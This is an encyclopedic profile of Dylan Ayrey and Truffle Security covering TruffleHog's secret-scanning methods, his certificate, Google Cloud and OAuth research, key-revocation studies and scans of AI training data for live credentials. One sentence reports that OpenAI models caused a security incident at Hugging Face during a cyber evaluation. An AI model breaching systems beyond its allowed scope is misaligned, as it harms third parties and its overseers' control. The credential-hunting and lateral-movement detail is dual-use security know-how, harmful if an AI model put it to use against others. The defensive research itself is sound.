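# Dylan Ayrey: from TruffleHog to Truffle Security and the study of leaked credentials in AI

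## Who is Dylan Ayrey, and how did TruffleHog begin?

Dylan Ayrey is a US-based security researcher who wrote TruffleHog, an open-source program that searches code for passwords and access keys that programmers have leaked by mistake. He worked in security at Salesforce and Netflix, and in 2021 he co-founded Truffle Security, which now develops the program. The company has since searched AI training data for the same kind of leak, and Ayrey speaks publicly about AI coding tools.

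### Keys left in code

Programs log in to one another much as people log in to websites. When a shop's website charges a card through a payment company, it sends the company an API key, a string of characters that proves the website may use the service. API keys, passwords, tokens and private encryption keys are all called secrets, or credentials, and whoever holds one can log in. The payment company usually cannot tell the shop from a thief who has copied the shop's key.

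Hardcoding means writing a secret directly into the source code instead of loading it from protected storage. It is the quickest way to get a program working, and it does no harm until a stranger can read the code. Millions of projects on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, are public. SecurityWeek's *“Truffle Hog” Tool Detects Secret Key Leaks on GitHub*, published around the time of TruffleHog's release, described bots that searched the site for keys to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing service. Thieves ran machines on the victims' accounts and left them with bills of thousands of dollars, which Amazon often refunded.

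Public GitHub code contained many secrets for the bots to find. CIO New Zealand's *This tool can help weed out hard-coded keys from software projects* (2017) reports that one researcher found almost 10,000 Amazon keys there in 2014, and that the security firm Detectify later found 1,500 keys to the workplace chat service Slack. The Morning Paper's *How bad can it git* (2019) summarizes a later, larger academic study, which found a median of 1,793 unique secrets a day over nearly six months of watching new files on GitHub. The researchers' search typically picked up a newly posted secret within 20 seconds, so a programmer who notices the mistake after a minute may already be too late.

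Deleting the key does not undo the leak. Most programmers keep their work in Git, a system that records every saved version of a project. Suppose a programmer saves a file containing a payment key on Monday, then removes the key and saves the file again on Tuesday. The current file no longer contains the key, but anyone who looks through the project's Git history can still find it in Monday's version, and again in Tuesday's entry as a removed line. The reliable remedy is to revoke the key, so that it stops working, and issue a new one.

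### A tool for earning bounties

Ayrey wrote TruffleHog to earn money by finding such keys. Many companies pay bug bounties to outsiders who report security flaws, and a working key in a public project usually counts as a flaw. In *Truffle Security raises $14 million Series A led by a16z* (2021), a post on the company's blog, Ayrey recalled that he was unemployed at the time and sitting on the couch of Dustin Decker, his future co-founder. They had been classmates at the Rochester Institute of Technology, according to Expa's *Founder Spotlight* (2023), a profile by one of the company's investors. The blog post also shows a key that Ayrey found in one of Netflix's public projects and reported. Netflix later hired him to do security work, though he does not claim that the report got him the job.

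Accounts, including Ayrey's own, differ on whether TruffleHog began in 2016 or 2017. His 2021 post gives 2017. Expa's profile gives 2016, and so does *We've been doing NHI since 2016* (2025), which Ayrey wrote with Brad Larsen and Zach Rice, who each wrote a rival scanner. The project's GitHub record, as copied by the software index Ecosyste.ms, gives a creation time of 05:08 UTC on 31 December 2016, so 2016 is correct. The first press reports followed in the second week of January 2017, which probably explains the other date.

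By then he was already slightly known for a demonstration of "pastejacking" that he had published in 2016. In pastejacking, a web page secretly changes the text a visitor copies, so that the visitor pastes a malicious command instead of the harmless one on the screen. When SecurityWeek wrote about TruffleHog, more than 700 GitHub users had starred it, but it was still his second most popular project, after the pastejacking demo.

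### How the first version worked

The original program was a short Python script. Ayrey's description of it, which SecurityWeek quoted, comes down to four steps:

1. Fetch a copy of the project with its whole history.
2. Go through every saved version on every branch (a parallel line of work) and compare each version with its neighbour, which yields a list of the lines that changed.
3. In those lines, pick out every unbroken run of more than 20 characters that uses only the hexadecimal alphabet (the digits and the letters a to f) or only the base64 alphabet (all letters, the digits and a few symbols).
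4. Measure how random each run looks, and print the ones that score high.

The choice of alphabets follows from how computers make keys. A developer at GoDaddy, which maintains a modified copy of TruffleHog called tartufo, explained this in a reply to sushantmimani (2022), *Entropy scanning producing extra (incorrect) outputs*. Serious systems generate secrets as random bytes, which are hard for people to work with, so software writes them as text, most often in hexadecimal or base64. A scanner that checks only those two encodings runs much faster than one that checks everything, but it misses any secret in another form, including most passwords that people make up.

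The measure of randomness is Shannon entropy, named after the mathematician Claude Shannon:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the fraction of the string made up of a given character, and the sum runs over all the different characters. The result is in bits per character. The string "aaaa" scores 0, "abab" scores 1 and "abcd" scores 2. A long English word scores low for its length because it repeats letters. For example, the 28-letter word "antidisestablishmentarianism" scores about 3.3 bits.

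The cut-offs were 4.5 bits for base64 and 3.0 for hexadecimal. The hexadecimal cut-off has to be lower because sixteen symbols can yield at most 4 bits, or a little more if upper- and lower-case letters count as different, as they did in the script. A copy of the program's early test code on GitHub checks one sample string of each kind against these cut-offs. The base64 sample contains each of the 65 permitted characters once and scores about 6.0 bits, the maximum for that alphabet.

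The program examined base64 strings of 21 or 22 characters, but they could never reach the fixed cut-off of 4.5 bits, however random they were. A string of n characters scores highest when no character repeats. Each p is then 1/n, and the sum comes to log₂ n, which is 4.46 bits for 22 characters and 4.52 for 23. Even at 23 characters, a single repeat lowers the score below the cut-off, and only about one random string in a hundred has no repeats. The method suited long keys. The secret half of an Amazon key has 40 characters, and a random base64 string of that length averages about 4.8 bits. The other half, a public identifier, has only 20 characters, so the script skipped it.

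False alarms were the bigger nuisance in practice. Entropy depends on how often each character occurs, not on the order of the characters, so the alphabet typed from a to z scores 4.7 bits and looks like a key. One reader commented on Hackaday's *trufflehog sniffs github for secret keys* (2017) that the program had flagged the digits of pi in his code, along with an image stored as base64 text. Pi was flagged because decimal digits are also hexadecimal characters, and ten digits used about equally often score about 3.3 bits, just over the cut-off of 3.0.

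File names cause the same problem. The complaint on GoDaddy's page concerned the path "b/Standards-Best-Practices/Speed-of-Delivery/TEMPLATE", which is plainly harmless. Its 53 characters have an entropy of 4.52 bits. Ayrey's original would have split the path at its hyphens, which are not in the standard base64 alphabet, and discarded the short pieces. GoDaddy's programmers had widened the alphabet to catch a variant of base64 that uses hyphens, so their version also picked up long file names.

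The GoDaddy developer explained that raising the cut-off fails because some real file names score exactly as high as real Amazon keys, so a cut-off high enough to ignore those file names would miss the keys too. He and his colleagues also tried measuring whether the characters ran in a suspiciously tidy order, but that could not separate the two groups either. Nobody seemed to know who had chosen the default setting they had inherited, or why.

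Ayrey's project added pattern checks fairly early. An early copy of its instructions, kept as GitHub's *Truffle Hog*, announces checks that match the known format of a particular service's keys, and an option to switch the entropy check off. Both were meant to reduce false alarms. Patterns work well for keys with a distinctive format, such as the Amazon identifiers that the entropy check ignored, but many keys have no such format, so entropy checks are still used. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), a paper on keys exposed in the code of live websites, recommends entropy for credentials without a known format, but warns that on its own it also flags hashed file names and encoded resources. Ayrey and colleagues now argue that both patterns and entropy give security teams too many false alarms, and that a scanner should test whether each key still logs in. They sell a scanner that does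 this, but the arithmetic above supports their claim about false alarms well enough.

### The DJI keys

A program that finds keys in other people's code is useful to thieves as well as bounty hunters. According to Expa's profile, some early users had "less legitimate" purposes. In April 2026, MITRE added the program to a public catalogue of techniques and software that attackers use (*TruffleHog*, 2026).

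In his account of TruffleHog's rise, Ayrey told Expa that a security researcher used the tool to find keys belonging to DJI, the Chinese drone maker, deep in a script on GitHub. DJI's software stops its drones from flying near airports and military sites. The researcher used the keys to unlock his own drone, then posted a toolkit on Twitter so that others could do the same. When the Chinese government noticed, it prosecuted the developer who had leaked the keys. The developer was sentenced to six months and fined $29,000.

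News reports confirm the leak and the punishment. *Engineer Jailed for Leaking Drone Giant DJI's Code Online* (Mo, 2019) cited the Shenzhen prosecutor as saying that the engineer received six months in prison and a fine of 200,000 yuan ($29,701). DJI confirmed that it was the company involved. The Register's *Github shrugs off drone maker DJI's crypto key DMCA takedown effort* (2018) reported that the leaked keys could decrypt flight-control software, though not the latest version, and that hobbyists were already distributing modified copies.

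The part about TruffleHog is harder to confirm. The Register's *Chinese dev jailed and fined for posting DJI's private keys on Github* (2019) credits researcher Kevin Finisterre with spotting the key and does not mention TruffleHog. The extracts from Finisterre's own account in sUAS News' *Don’t mess with bug bounty hunters, DJI full infrastructure compromise* (2017) don't mention it either. In them, he describes coming across DJI's Amazon keys in a public project one afternoon in September 2017, and adds that others had already told the company about a leaked website key. Ayrey does not name the researcher he refers to, so he may mean someone else.

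The accounts also differ on the motive for the prosecution. Prosecutors charged the engineer with infringing trade secrets, over code for agricultural drones, and put DJI's loss at 1.16 million yuan. In reporting their statement, Mo does not mention drones in forbidden airspace. It is quite possible that TruffleHog found the keys, but the evidence is Ayrey's word, given to an investor in his company more than five years later. TruffleHog had already received some public attention before the case, since the trade press had covered it eight months before Finisterre's find.

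The case does show how little control an owner has after a leak. The keys had been public for two to four years. By the time DJI asked GitHub to take the code down, Finisterre had made his own copies, which GitHub's terms allow for any public project. He contested the request, DJI missed the deadline to reply, and GitHub put the copies back online.

### Research before the company

TruffleHog stayed a side project for four years while Ayrey worked in security jobs, including at Salesforce and Netflix. His conference talks from that period cover the related problem of access that remains after it is no longer needed or is broader than its owner realises.

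The first was at DEF CON, a large hacker conference in Las Vegas, on 12 August 2018. *Lost and Found Certificates* (Foster and Ayrey, 2018) examined what happens when a domain name changes owners. People rent domain names for a year or more at a time, but the certificate a website uses to prove its identity to browsers can outlast the rental. If Alice rents foo.com for one year, obtains a three-year certificate, and then lets the name lapse, Bob can take it over while she still holds a valid certificate for up to two more years. During that time, she can impersonate Bob's site if she can intercept traffic between it and its visitors.

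To see how common this was, Ian Foster and Ayrey compared public certificate logs with old registration records for 3 million domains, about 1 percent of the internet by their estimate. Registration records don't directly show sales, so they inferred them from changes in expiry dates, email contacts and registrars, and warned that this method could both miss sales and find false ones. They found that 0.45 percent of domains had certificates that predated a change of owner, and a quarter of those certificates had not expired. One example was stripe.com, which had a certificate issued under its previous owner that was still valid when the payment company took over the domain.

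Foster and Ayrey's slides give a total of 1.5 million domains. This looks like an extrapolation from the sample, because it fits 0.45 percent of all the domains on the internet. It cannot be a count, because 0.45 percent of 3 million is about 13,500.

They also found that the remedy, revoking the certificate, could be used as an attack. Many certificates cover several unrelated domains, and industry rules require the issuer to revoke a certificate within 24 hours if its details are no longer correct. Someone who buys one lapsed domain on a shared certificate could therefore have the whole certificate revoked and knock the other sites offline. About 2 percent of domains shared a certificate in this way. When the pair tried to revoke their own certificates through four issuers, some issuers took between a day and several weeks, some never did it, and one support representative tried to sell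 them a new certificate instead.

Three days after the talk, Thayer (2018), in *DEFCON Talk*, brought it to the mailing list where Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, discusses its security policy. Foster and Ayrey said that Google added automatic detection of affected certificates to its Firebase hosting service, and that the network company Fastly told affected customers to replace their certificates. The pair advised site owners to keep monitoring the public logs for old certificates. Their suggestions to the industry included shorter-lived certificates and a warning from registrars when a domain for sale already has a certificate.

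Ayrey's other project in these years concerned Google Cloud, Google's rented computing service. He presented it twice within a week in August 2020, at the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences. *Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation in GCP* (Donovan and Ayrey, 2020) describes how an intruder could exploit a default setting. Programs on Google Cloud run under service accounts, which are identities made for software instead of people. By default, many services had a permission called actAs, which let them take on the identity of every other service account in the same project. Those accounts often had rights in other projects as well. An intruder who took over one minor program could therefore use a stronger identity to enter the next project, and repeat this through much of an organisation without installing any malicious software.

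Ayrey and Allison Donovan, who worked on cloud security at the self-driving car company Cruise, released tools to carry out the attack, detect it and close the gaps. Google responded within a month. Ayrey noted in the announcement for a follow-up webinar, *GCP Lateral Movement and Privileged Escalation Spill Over and Updates from Google* (2020), that Google had published advice for customers and added a policy setting to block escalation through certain roles. Black Hat's summary, *GCP Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation* (2020), still listed privilege escalation as a problem across the platform.

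## How did a side project become a company, and what does the company do?

Ayrey never planned to turn TruffleHog into a business. He told Expa that he presented it at conferences and maintained it on nights and weekends. Companies were using API keys to connect more of their software, so they were leaking more keys. Early in 2021 he left Netflix to work on TruffleHog full time. Decker, a former classmate, and Julian Dunning, who had worked with Ayrey as a security consultant, also left their jobs to join him as co-founders.

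The three first planned to raise money only from friends and family, but the free tool had already attracted investors. Expa and several other firms backed an early round. Andreessen Horowitz, a large Silicon Valley venture capital firm, then led a $14 million Series A, which the company announced in December 2021. In *Investing in Truffle Security*, Casado (2021) wrote that Andreessen Horowitz had looked into large breaches and found that a disclosed secret was central to almost every one. This is an investor's impression, and he gave no count.

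The company raised another $25 million in November 2025, in a Series B co-led by Intel Capital and Andreessen Horowitz. Intel Capital's *Truffle Security Raises $25 Million Series B to Expand NHI Security* (2025) reports that revenue had more than doubled in a year, but does not give the starting figure. It also reports that the free program was run over 250,000 times a day. Casado's figure four years earlier was 5,000 daily deployments.

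### What is free and what is paid

The free program includes all the code that recognises and tests secrets. Ayrey told Expa that the free and paid versions look for exactly the same ones. Customers pay for TruffleHog Enterprise, which monitors a company's systems continuously. According to Intel Capital's *Secrets, Everywhere*, the paid product also searches outside code, in places such as Slack, Google Drive and the ticket tracker Jira, and connects to the software staff use to log problems to fix.

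Ayrey says the split exists so that researchers and small shops can use the tool while large customers pay for its development. "We would have everything be open source if we could," he said. The arrangement also helps the business. Free users made the tool well known enough to attract investors, and outside programmers contribute code that detects new types of secret, which benefits paying customers.

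Truffle Security also hired developers of competing scanners. Rice, who wrote the free scanner Gitleaks in 2018, joined in 2023, and Larsen, who released Nosey Parker in 2022, joined in 2025. Rice may have since left. The notes for *Intro to Secret Scanning Research*, a 2026 workshop by Rice and Joe Leon, describe Rice as building a new scanner, Betterleaks, and Leon as a former leader of Truffle Security's research.

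### Following one key

The original TruffleHog looked for strings that seemed random. Version 3, which Ayrey (2022) announced in *Introducing TruffleHog v3*, instead has a separate detector for each type of secret, and each detector tests what it finds. Version 3 began with 639 types and now covers more than 800.

Suppose a programmer leaves an Amazon key in a settings file. TruffleHog first searches the file for a short piece of fixed text found in such keys, like the letters AKIA at the start of the identifier. This is much faster than matching a full pattern, so TruffleHog runs the pattern check only on files that pass, to pick out the identifier and the secret half of the key.

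TruffleHog then verifies the pair by sending it to Amazon in a GetCallerIdentity request, which only identifies whose key it is. If Amazon returns an account, the key is live. The choice of request matters because the scanner is logging in with somebody else's key. Leon writes in *How TruffleHog Verifies Secrets* that the company picks requests that change no data and cost the owner nothing. Some services, such as the networking company Tailscale, have set up an address just for these tests.

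A live key may give access to one test folder or to a whole company, so later versions of TruffleHog can also analyse what a key gives access to. In October 2025 Ayrey and colleagues counted just over 40 analysers for this, about one for every twenty types of secret the program could detect. The company sells deeper analysers for Google Cloud and, since 2026, for Amazon. A key's own permissions can be misleading. Webinar notes on Truffle Security's *Events* page describe an Amazon key that seems to allow only routine work but can take on a role that reads a company's live secrets. Ayrey and Donovan had described the same kind of hidden access in Google Cloud in 2020.

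The owner then has to log in to Amazon, create a new key, switch programs to it and deactivate the old one. A second scan should then show that the old key no longer works.

### What the login test misses

Verification is good at ruling out false alarms. An entropy check may mistake the digits of pi for a key, but a login attempt with them will fail. Verification is more likely to err by rejecting a key that works. Leon gives several examples. The web-scraping service Zenscrape returns an error when a customer has used up a quota, even if the key is good. The payment company Braintree reports success almost every time, so the scanner has to read the rest of the reply. If a server is down, the test can't show whether the key works. Services also change their systems without warning, and the company needs a working test key for each of about 800 services, most of which it doesn't otherwise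 use.

Engineers judge a scanner by its precision, the share of its alerts that are real, and its recall, the share of real secrets that it finds. A login test raises precision but cannot raise recall, because it only checks strings that a detector has already picked out. A password that someone made up for an internal system may match no detector, and the scanner may be unable to reach that system to test it.

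A security team that acts only on verified keys will therefore overlook some serious leaks. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026) cites an estimate by GitGuardian that sorting alerts by validity alone misses 46 percent of critical secrets. GitGuardian has a commercial interest in that number because it sells a rival scanner, but the way the test works means it will miss some critical secrets.

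### Signing in as a former employee

Ayrey and Foster had studied what happens when a domain name changes owners in 2018. In January 2025, Ayrey returned to the subject, this time looking at "Sign in with Google", the button that lets people use a Google account to log in to other companies' services. *Millions of Accounts Vulnerable due to Google’s OAuth Flaw* describes how he bought the domain of one failed startup and re-created its employees' email accounts. SecurityWeek noted that this does not restore the old emails. But Ayrey could still use the addresses to log in to former employees' accounts at Slack, Zoom, ChatGPT and other services, including personnel systems that held tax documents and social security numbers.

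The weakness lies in how those services recognise a user. When someone clicks the button, Google usually sends the service their email address and their company's domain. Neither changes when a stranger buys the domain, so a service that checks only those cannot tell the stranger from the former employee. Google also sends an identifier, "sub", that is supposed to stay with one account permanently. Ayrey argued that services can't rely on it, because an engineer at a major technology company had told him that it changed in about 0.04 percent of logins, which affected hundreds of that company's users in a week. He asked Google to add two identifiers that never change, one for the user and one for the company's workspace.

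His estimate of the scale is much weaker than his demonstration. Using Crunchbase, a database of startups, he found more than 100,000 domains of failed startups for sale. He then guessed that each startup had ten employees and used ten services, which gives 10 million accounts. He left out his own figure that only half of startups use Google for email, which would cut the total to 5 million. His post also opens by warning that "millions of Americans" are at risk, but 100,000 startups with ten employees each would have only one million employees.

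Ayrey reported the problem on 30 September 2024. Google closed the report two days later as "won't fix" and classed it as fraud and abuse, not as a flaw in its login system. On 9 December, the hacker conference ShmooCon accepted his talk on the subject. Ten days later, Google reopened the report. It later paid him $1,337 and said it was working on a fix, but would not tell him what the fix was. The timing suggests but doesn't prove that the planned talk led Google to reopen the report.

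Others disputed that the fault was Google's. Computing's *Vulnerability in Google’s OAuth System exposes millions to risk* reported that Google acknowledged the issue but considered its existing protection strong and placed the responsibility on businesses. Warren Parad, who writes for the login company Authress, answered the title of his article, *Are millions of accounts vulnerable due to Google's OAuth Flaw?*, with "a resounding No". The dispute depends largely on whether the "sub" identifier is reliable. If it is, services could have protected their users by checking it. Ayrey's evidence that it isn't comes from one unnamed engineer. Either way, his test showed that real services were leaving former employees' accounts open to whoever bought the domain.

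### The case for revocation

Ayrey sees leaked keys in much the same way, as access that somebody should have shut off. He and Rice argue in *Secrets in Source Code Are Not A Code Security Problem* that companies give this job to the wrong people. Most companies treat a key in the code as a programming error to catch in review and fix by editing the file. But editing the file doesn't stop the key from working, and the old version may already be on dozens of colleagues' laptops. The owner has to revoke the key in the system that issued it, then test it to confirm that it no longer works.

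They add that many keys leak from places other than code. Their examples include Twitter, which intruders breached with a key from its Slack messages, and Okta, a login company, where the keys were in support tickets. The limits on what a key can do, which determine how much damage a thief can cause, are also set where the key is issued.

Ayrey and Rice's argument that leaked keys have "very little to do with code security" understates prevention, though it is right about how to deal with keys that have already leaked. GitHub now blocks uploads that contain certain recognisable secrets, and Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) found that this roughly halves the rate at which those secrets reach public code. The block doesn't help with keys that are already public, and about half of the live keys in the study were types it lets through by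 default.

The best evidence that owners neglect revocation comes from *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked*, in which Leon followed 10,000 working secrets that appeared on public GitHub in September and October 2023 and tested each one daily for 31 days. At the end, 74 percent still worked. Most owners who revoked a key did so within three days. More than half of the keys that disappeared from GitHub still worked, so their owners had hidden them without revoking them.

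A 31-day study can't justify the "never" in Leon's title, but longer checks also found that most leaked credentials still worked. In 2026 the company retested 10,616 Amazon keys that had leaked since 2022. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Thousands of Leaked AWS Access Keys Still Active*, reported that 9,308 (88 percent) still worked and that 768 of them gave full control of a corporate account. GitGuardian found that 64 percent of the valid secrets it had discovered in 2022 still worked in January 2026. Both companies profit from alarm about leaks, but they are competitors and reached similar results separately.

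In the study of 543,699 credentials, researchers tested keys from a public snapshot of 224 million GitHub projects and found that half of the live ones had been exposed for at least 784 days. The oldest dated from 2009. The title's claim that nobody revoked them is true by definition, because the count includes only keys that still worked. The count therefore can't be used to work out what share of owners had revoked theirs.

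Many owners try to fix a leak, but in the wrong way. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* traced more than 22,000 secrets on GitLab and Bitbucket, two rivals of GitHub. Most of the developers who tried to fix a leak overwrote the file, deleted the project or rewrote its history, all of which leave the key working.

### The CISA key

A contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, made a similar mistake in November 2025 by putting passwords and keys in a public GitHub project named "Private-CISA". The journalist Brian Krebs reported the leak on 18 May 2026, and the project went offline within hours. CISA told him there was no indication that anyone had compromised sensitive data.

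Two days later, one of the most powerful keys still worked. In *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days After Krebs Reported It Leaked*, Ayrey wrote that his company had rebuilt the deleted project from public archives and tested the keys in it. The powerful key belonged to a GitHub App, a program with its own access to GitHub. The key could read all the code in one of CISA's GitHub organisations and change the settings of every project there. The company told Krebs, who told CISA, and by 21 May the key no longer worked. Other, less powerful tokens still did.

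Ayrey says the delay occurred because the agency faced more than ten different replacement procedures at six or more suppliers. Someone also had to work out what each key was for. An ordinary scanner would have identified the GitHub key only as a private key. To find out what it opened, the researchers had to combine it with an ID number from another file, which TruffleHog could not yet do by itself. They could not test the leaked keys to Amazon's government cloud from outside, so they could not determine how many of the secrets were live.

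Leaked GitHub App keys turned out to be a common problem. In September 2026, Mascellino reported in *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* that GitGuardian had found 474 that still worked, some with administrator access.

### Asking the issuers to act

The services that issue keys could revoke leaked ones when the owners don't, but few large services do. In a sponsored interview for Risky Bulletin's *Inside CISA's disastrous secrets leak* (2026), Ayrey said that OpenAI and Slack revoke exposed keys outright, but that Amazon, Google and most other cloud companies usually don't. GitHub forwards the secrets it finds to the companies that issued them, but does not require those companies to revoke them. Issuers have a reason to hesitate, because revoking a key without warning could take down a customer's website that depends on it.

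GitHub has gone further with some of its own credentials. In March, it extended a service that lets anyone who finds an exposed GitHub token submit it for automatic revocation, even if it belongs to someone else (GitHub, 2026). This is harder to abuse than the certificate rules that Foster and Ayrey criticised in 2018, because a person must already have the working token to cancel it. The service does not accept the private keys of GitHub Apps, so it would not have covered CISA's key. *This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, 2026) proposes a common standard for all issuers, under which every leaked key would be revoked or being revoked within sixty seconds of its discovery.

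Truffle Security launched its Secrets Revocation Program in late 2026. The company scans nearly two petabytes (two million gigabytes) of public data a month and asks issuers to revoke the live keys it finds. In the announcement on the company's blog, *The Dig*, Luke Marshall and Ayrey write that it is tracking 1.4 million live secrets. This is not the number that issuers have revoked, although the post's title refers to "revoking 1.4 million live secrets". The post names six issuers, including the messaging company Twilio and the AI-sharing site Hugging Face, but not Amazon or Google.

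### Attackers run it too

In September 2025, a worm (a malicious program that spreads by itself) called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. Xygeni's *Npm Worms, AI Attacks, and the New Supply Chain Threats* reports about 700 infected package versions and a second wave in November. The worm ran TruffleHog to find credentials, which it stole and used to spread.

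Ayrey acknowledged this in Truffle Security's *The Rise of API Worms*, which he wrote after the second wave. He said he had predicted such worms four years earlier and expected worse ones, because each stolen key can lead to a system that holds more keys. He recommended cleaning up exposed keys everywhere, replacing every key that leaks, and designing systems on the assumption that keys will leak. He did not apologise for the tool or propose restricting it.

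Withdrawing TruffleHog would probably not have stopped the worm. Thieves' bots were already collecting Amazon keys from GitHub when TruffleHog first came out, and other free scanners exist. But TruffleHog does give attackers some help. Ayrey and colleagues advertise it as the only open-source scanner that tests every type of secret it detects, and if that is true, thieves cannot get the same service elsewhere for free. Ayrey has also announced that it can recognise some "canaries", decoy keys that alert the defender when somebody tries them, without setting them off. This helps researchers avoid false alarms, but it is at least as useful to thieves.

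His remedy of revoking keys is sound whether or not the tool should be public, because a worm can't use a revoked key. But he may have exaggerated how many keys need revoking. The post says that millions of live keys are on public GitHub. The company later counted 543,699. That count omits Git history and side branches, so the true figure is higher, but in late 2026 the company was tracking only 1.4 million live secrets in total.

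## What did the company find in AI training data?

Language models learn to write code from huge collections of text, much of which AI developers copy from public websites and code projects. Programmers leak keys in those places, so the collections contain keys. Truffle Security counted the keys that still worked, first in an archive of the web and then in datasets shared on Hugging Face.

### Keys in an archive of the web

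Common Crawl is a free archive of web pages that many AI developers use for training. In *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, Leon (2025) searched its December 2024 edition. A month earlier, he had written about chatbots that told programmers to hardcode their keys, and he wondered whether they had learned this from their training data.

The archive came in 90,000 files. Twenty rented servers each fetched a file, unpacked it, split it into separate records and ran TruffleHog on them, then fetched the next. The scanner recorded a secret only if the secret worked for logging in. Leon's team first tried to skip records that could not contain secrets, but identifying those records took longer than scanning everything.

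The scan found 11,908 live secrets of 219 types. They appeared on 2.76 million of the archive's 2.67 billion pages, or about one page in a thousand. Some press reports put the number of affected pages at 2.76 billion, more than the archive contains.

Sixty-three percent of the secrets appeared on more than one page. One key to Walk Score, a service that rates how walkable a neighbourhood is, appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Secrets repeat partly because some web developers use the same key for several clients' sites, which also lets a stranger identify the clients. Keys to Mailchimp, an email marketing service, were the most common type. Developers had put nearly 1,500 of them in code that every visitor's browser downloads, so a thief could take one and send phishing emails in the owner's name.

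The title of Leon's post is misleading. His team scanned the public Common Crawl archive, which he says the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trains on, but never had DeepSeek's own dataset. Common Crawl's *December 2024 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2024) gives this edition's release date as 18 December. DeepSeek released V3, the model behind its chatbot when Leon wrote, eight days later, so V3 is very unlikely to have learned from that edition. Earlier editions probably contained similar keys.

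Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, criticise the scan on two grounds. Common Crawl saves only what a server first sends, so it misses keys in code that a page loads afterwards. The scan also didn't separate sensitive keys from those that owners publish on purpose, such as some keys that let a page display a map, so it probably overstates the danger.

For their own study, they ran TruffleHog on the home pages of about 10 million websites and everything those pages load. They counted only keys to 14 services where a theft could do serious harm, and found 1,748 live ones on 9,804 sites. This count is a better measure of the danger than Leon's total, though it leaves out every other service. TruffleHog had flagged about 2 million strings for the 14 services, and only 0.09 percent of them worked.

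On a podcast from the security training institute SANS, host Johannes Ullrich said Leon's result was unsurprising because crawlers quickly copy whatever is public. He added that it is hard to tell whether a working key is in real use or only part of a demonstration.

### Every public dataset on Hugging Face

Ayrey then turned to the datasets on Hugging Face. He gave an interim report in March 2026 at BSidesSF, a security conference in San Francisco. Accounts of the talk differ on how many secrets he found. *Hugging Face security analysis*, by it4sec, gives around 70,000 live secrets after a scan of about a quarter of the site, while Conference Intel's *Follow the data to learn the secret* gives 100,000. Some of the keys were inside image files. ComfyUI, a popular image-making program, can save its whole set of instructions, including the user's API keys, in the finished picture.

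Ayrey published the full results that summer in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*. The post is dated 1 June 2026, but it mentions news about OpenAI and Hugging Face that did not break until July. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 21 July that its models had caused a security incident, which Hugging Face had disclosed the week before. An archived copy of the post from 1 August already mentions this news, so the current wording dates from late July. Ayrey may have published an earlier version in June.

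His team copied every public dataset, including all its branches and large files, unpacked the contents into plain text and ran TruffleHog with login tests switched on. The scan covered 187 million files and 7.6 petabytes, about nineteen times as much data as the Common Crawl scan. The team found 221,303 different live secrets in 6,003 datasets. Only about 670,000 of the site's roughly 815,000 datasets finished scanning without errors, so the true number is probably higher. Fewer than one dataset in a hundred contained a live secret, but those that did include some of the largest and most heavily used.

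The two scans found almost the same density of secrets:

- Common Crawl: 11,908 ÷ 400 terabytes = 29.8 per terabyte
- Hugging Face: 221,303 ÷ 7,600 terabytes = 29.1 per terabyte

The figure of 30 secrets per terabyte depends on how the data is measured and what it contains, so it isn't a general rate of leakage. Leon describes his 400 terabytes as compressed data, but Common Crawl gives the size as about 433 terabytes uncompressed and 89 compressed. Using the compressed size, the figure would be 134 per terabyte. Ayrey doesn't say whether he measured his 7.6 petabytes before or after unpacking, and many dataset files are compressed. Hugging Face also holds images, sound recordings and repackaged copies of the same text, which add to the total size but contribute few new secrets.

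Truffle Security later scanned 224 million GitHub projects in The Stack v3, a snapshot meant for training language models. It found 3.72 live secrets per million files last changed in 2014 and 11.62 per million files last changed in 2025, and concluded that the rate of leaks keeps climbing. But it tested all the keys in July 2026. By then, owners of the 2014 keys had had over a decade to revoke them or close their accounts, so some of the apparent rise may be because more of the old keys had already been disabled.

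### How copying spreads a leak

Most of the secrets on Hugging Face had leaked somewhere else first. A programmer might save a key in a public GitHub project, and someone then copies that project into a large collection such as The Stack. Other people filter the collection, for example by removing duplicates or keeping only one programming language, and publish the result as a new dataset that still contains the key.

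Ayrey found that 44 percent of the live secrets were in more than one dataset, and that 19,380 were in ten or more. Nearly all of those 19,380 had passed through one of the big scraped collections. The Stack and its offshoots held 51,571 live keys. Dolma, a family of datasets that the Allen Institute for AI built to train its open models, held 28,110.

Chatbot conversations can spread a leak in the same way. Somebody pasted a key to Infura, a service that connects programs to blockchains, into a ChatGPT conversation. The conversation ended up in WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, and other people reused it. Ayrey found the key at 10,162 places in 1,131 datasets. An Amazon key linked to a Brazilian lending company spread in a similar way through another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, which others had copied about 18 times.

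Revoking the Infura key disables every copy of it, as Ayrey says in his post. His earlier statement in the same post that "revoking it at the source does nothing about the other 1,130 copies" is wrong if taken literally.

### What the keys could open

The team used the keys only to log in and to read summary information, such as the size of a database. Ayrey considers the most dangerous keys to be those that let someone change software other people install. He found 349 live GitHub tokens, 223 of which gave access to alter every project their owner could alter. Another 318 tokens allowed uploads to Docker Hub, a library of ready-to-run programs. One GitHub token belonged to the founder of a directory for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools. The founder's account was linked to the standard's official organisation. The team looked for live keys to npm and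 to PyPI, its Python equivalent, and found none.

The data also contained 787 live tokens for Hugging Face itself. Of these, 237 allowed changes to the owner's models or datasets, so a thief could have planted a malicious model under a trusted name. Other keys gave access to cloud accounts, company chat and email services, and 8,594 databases.

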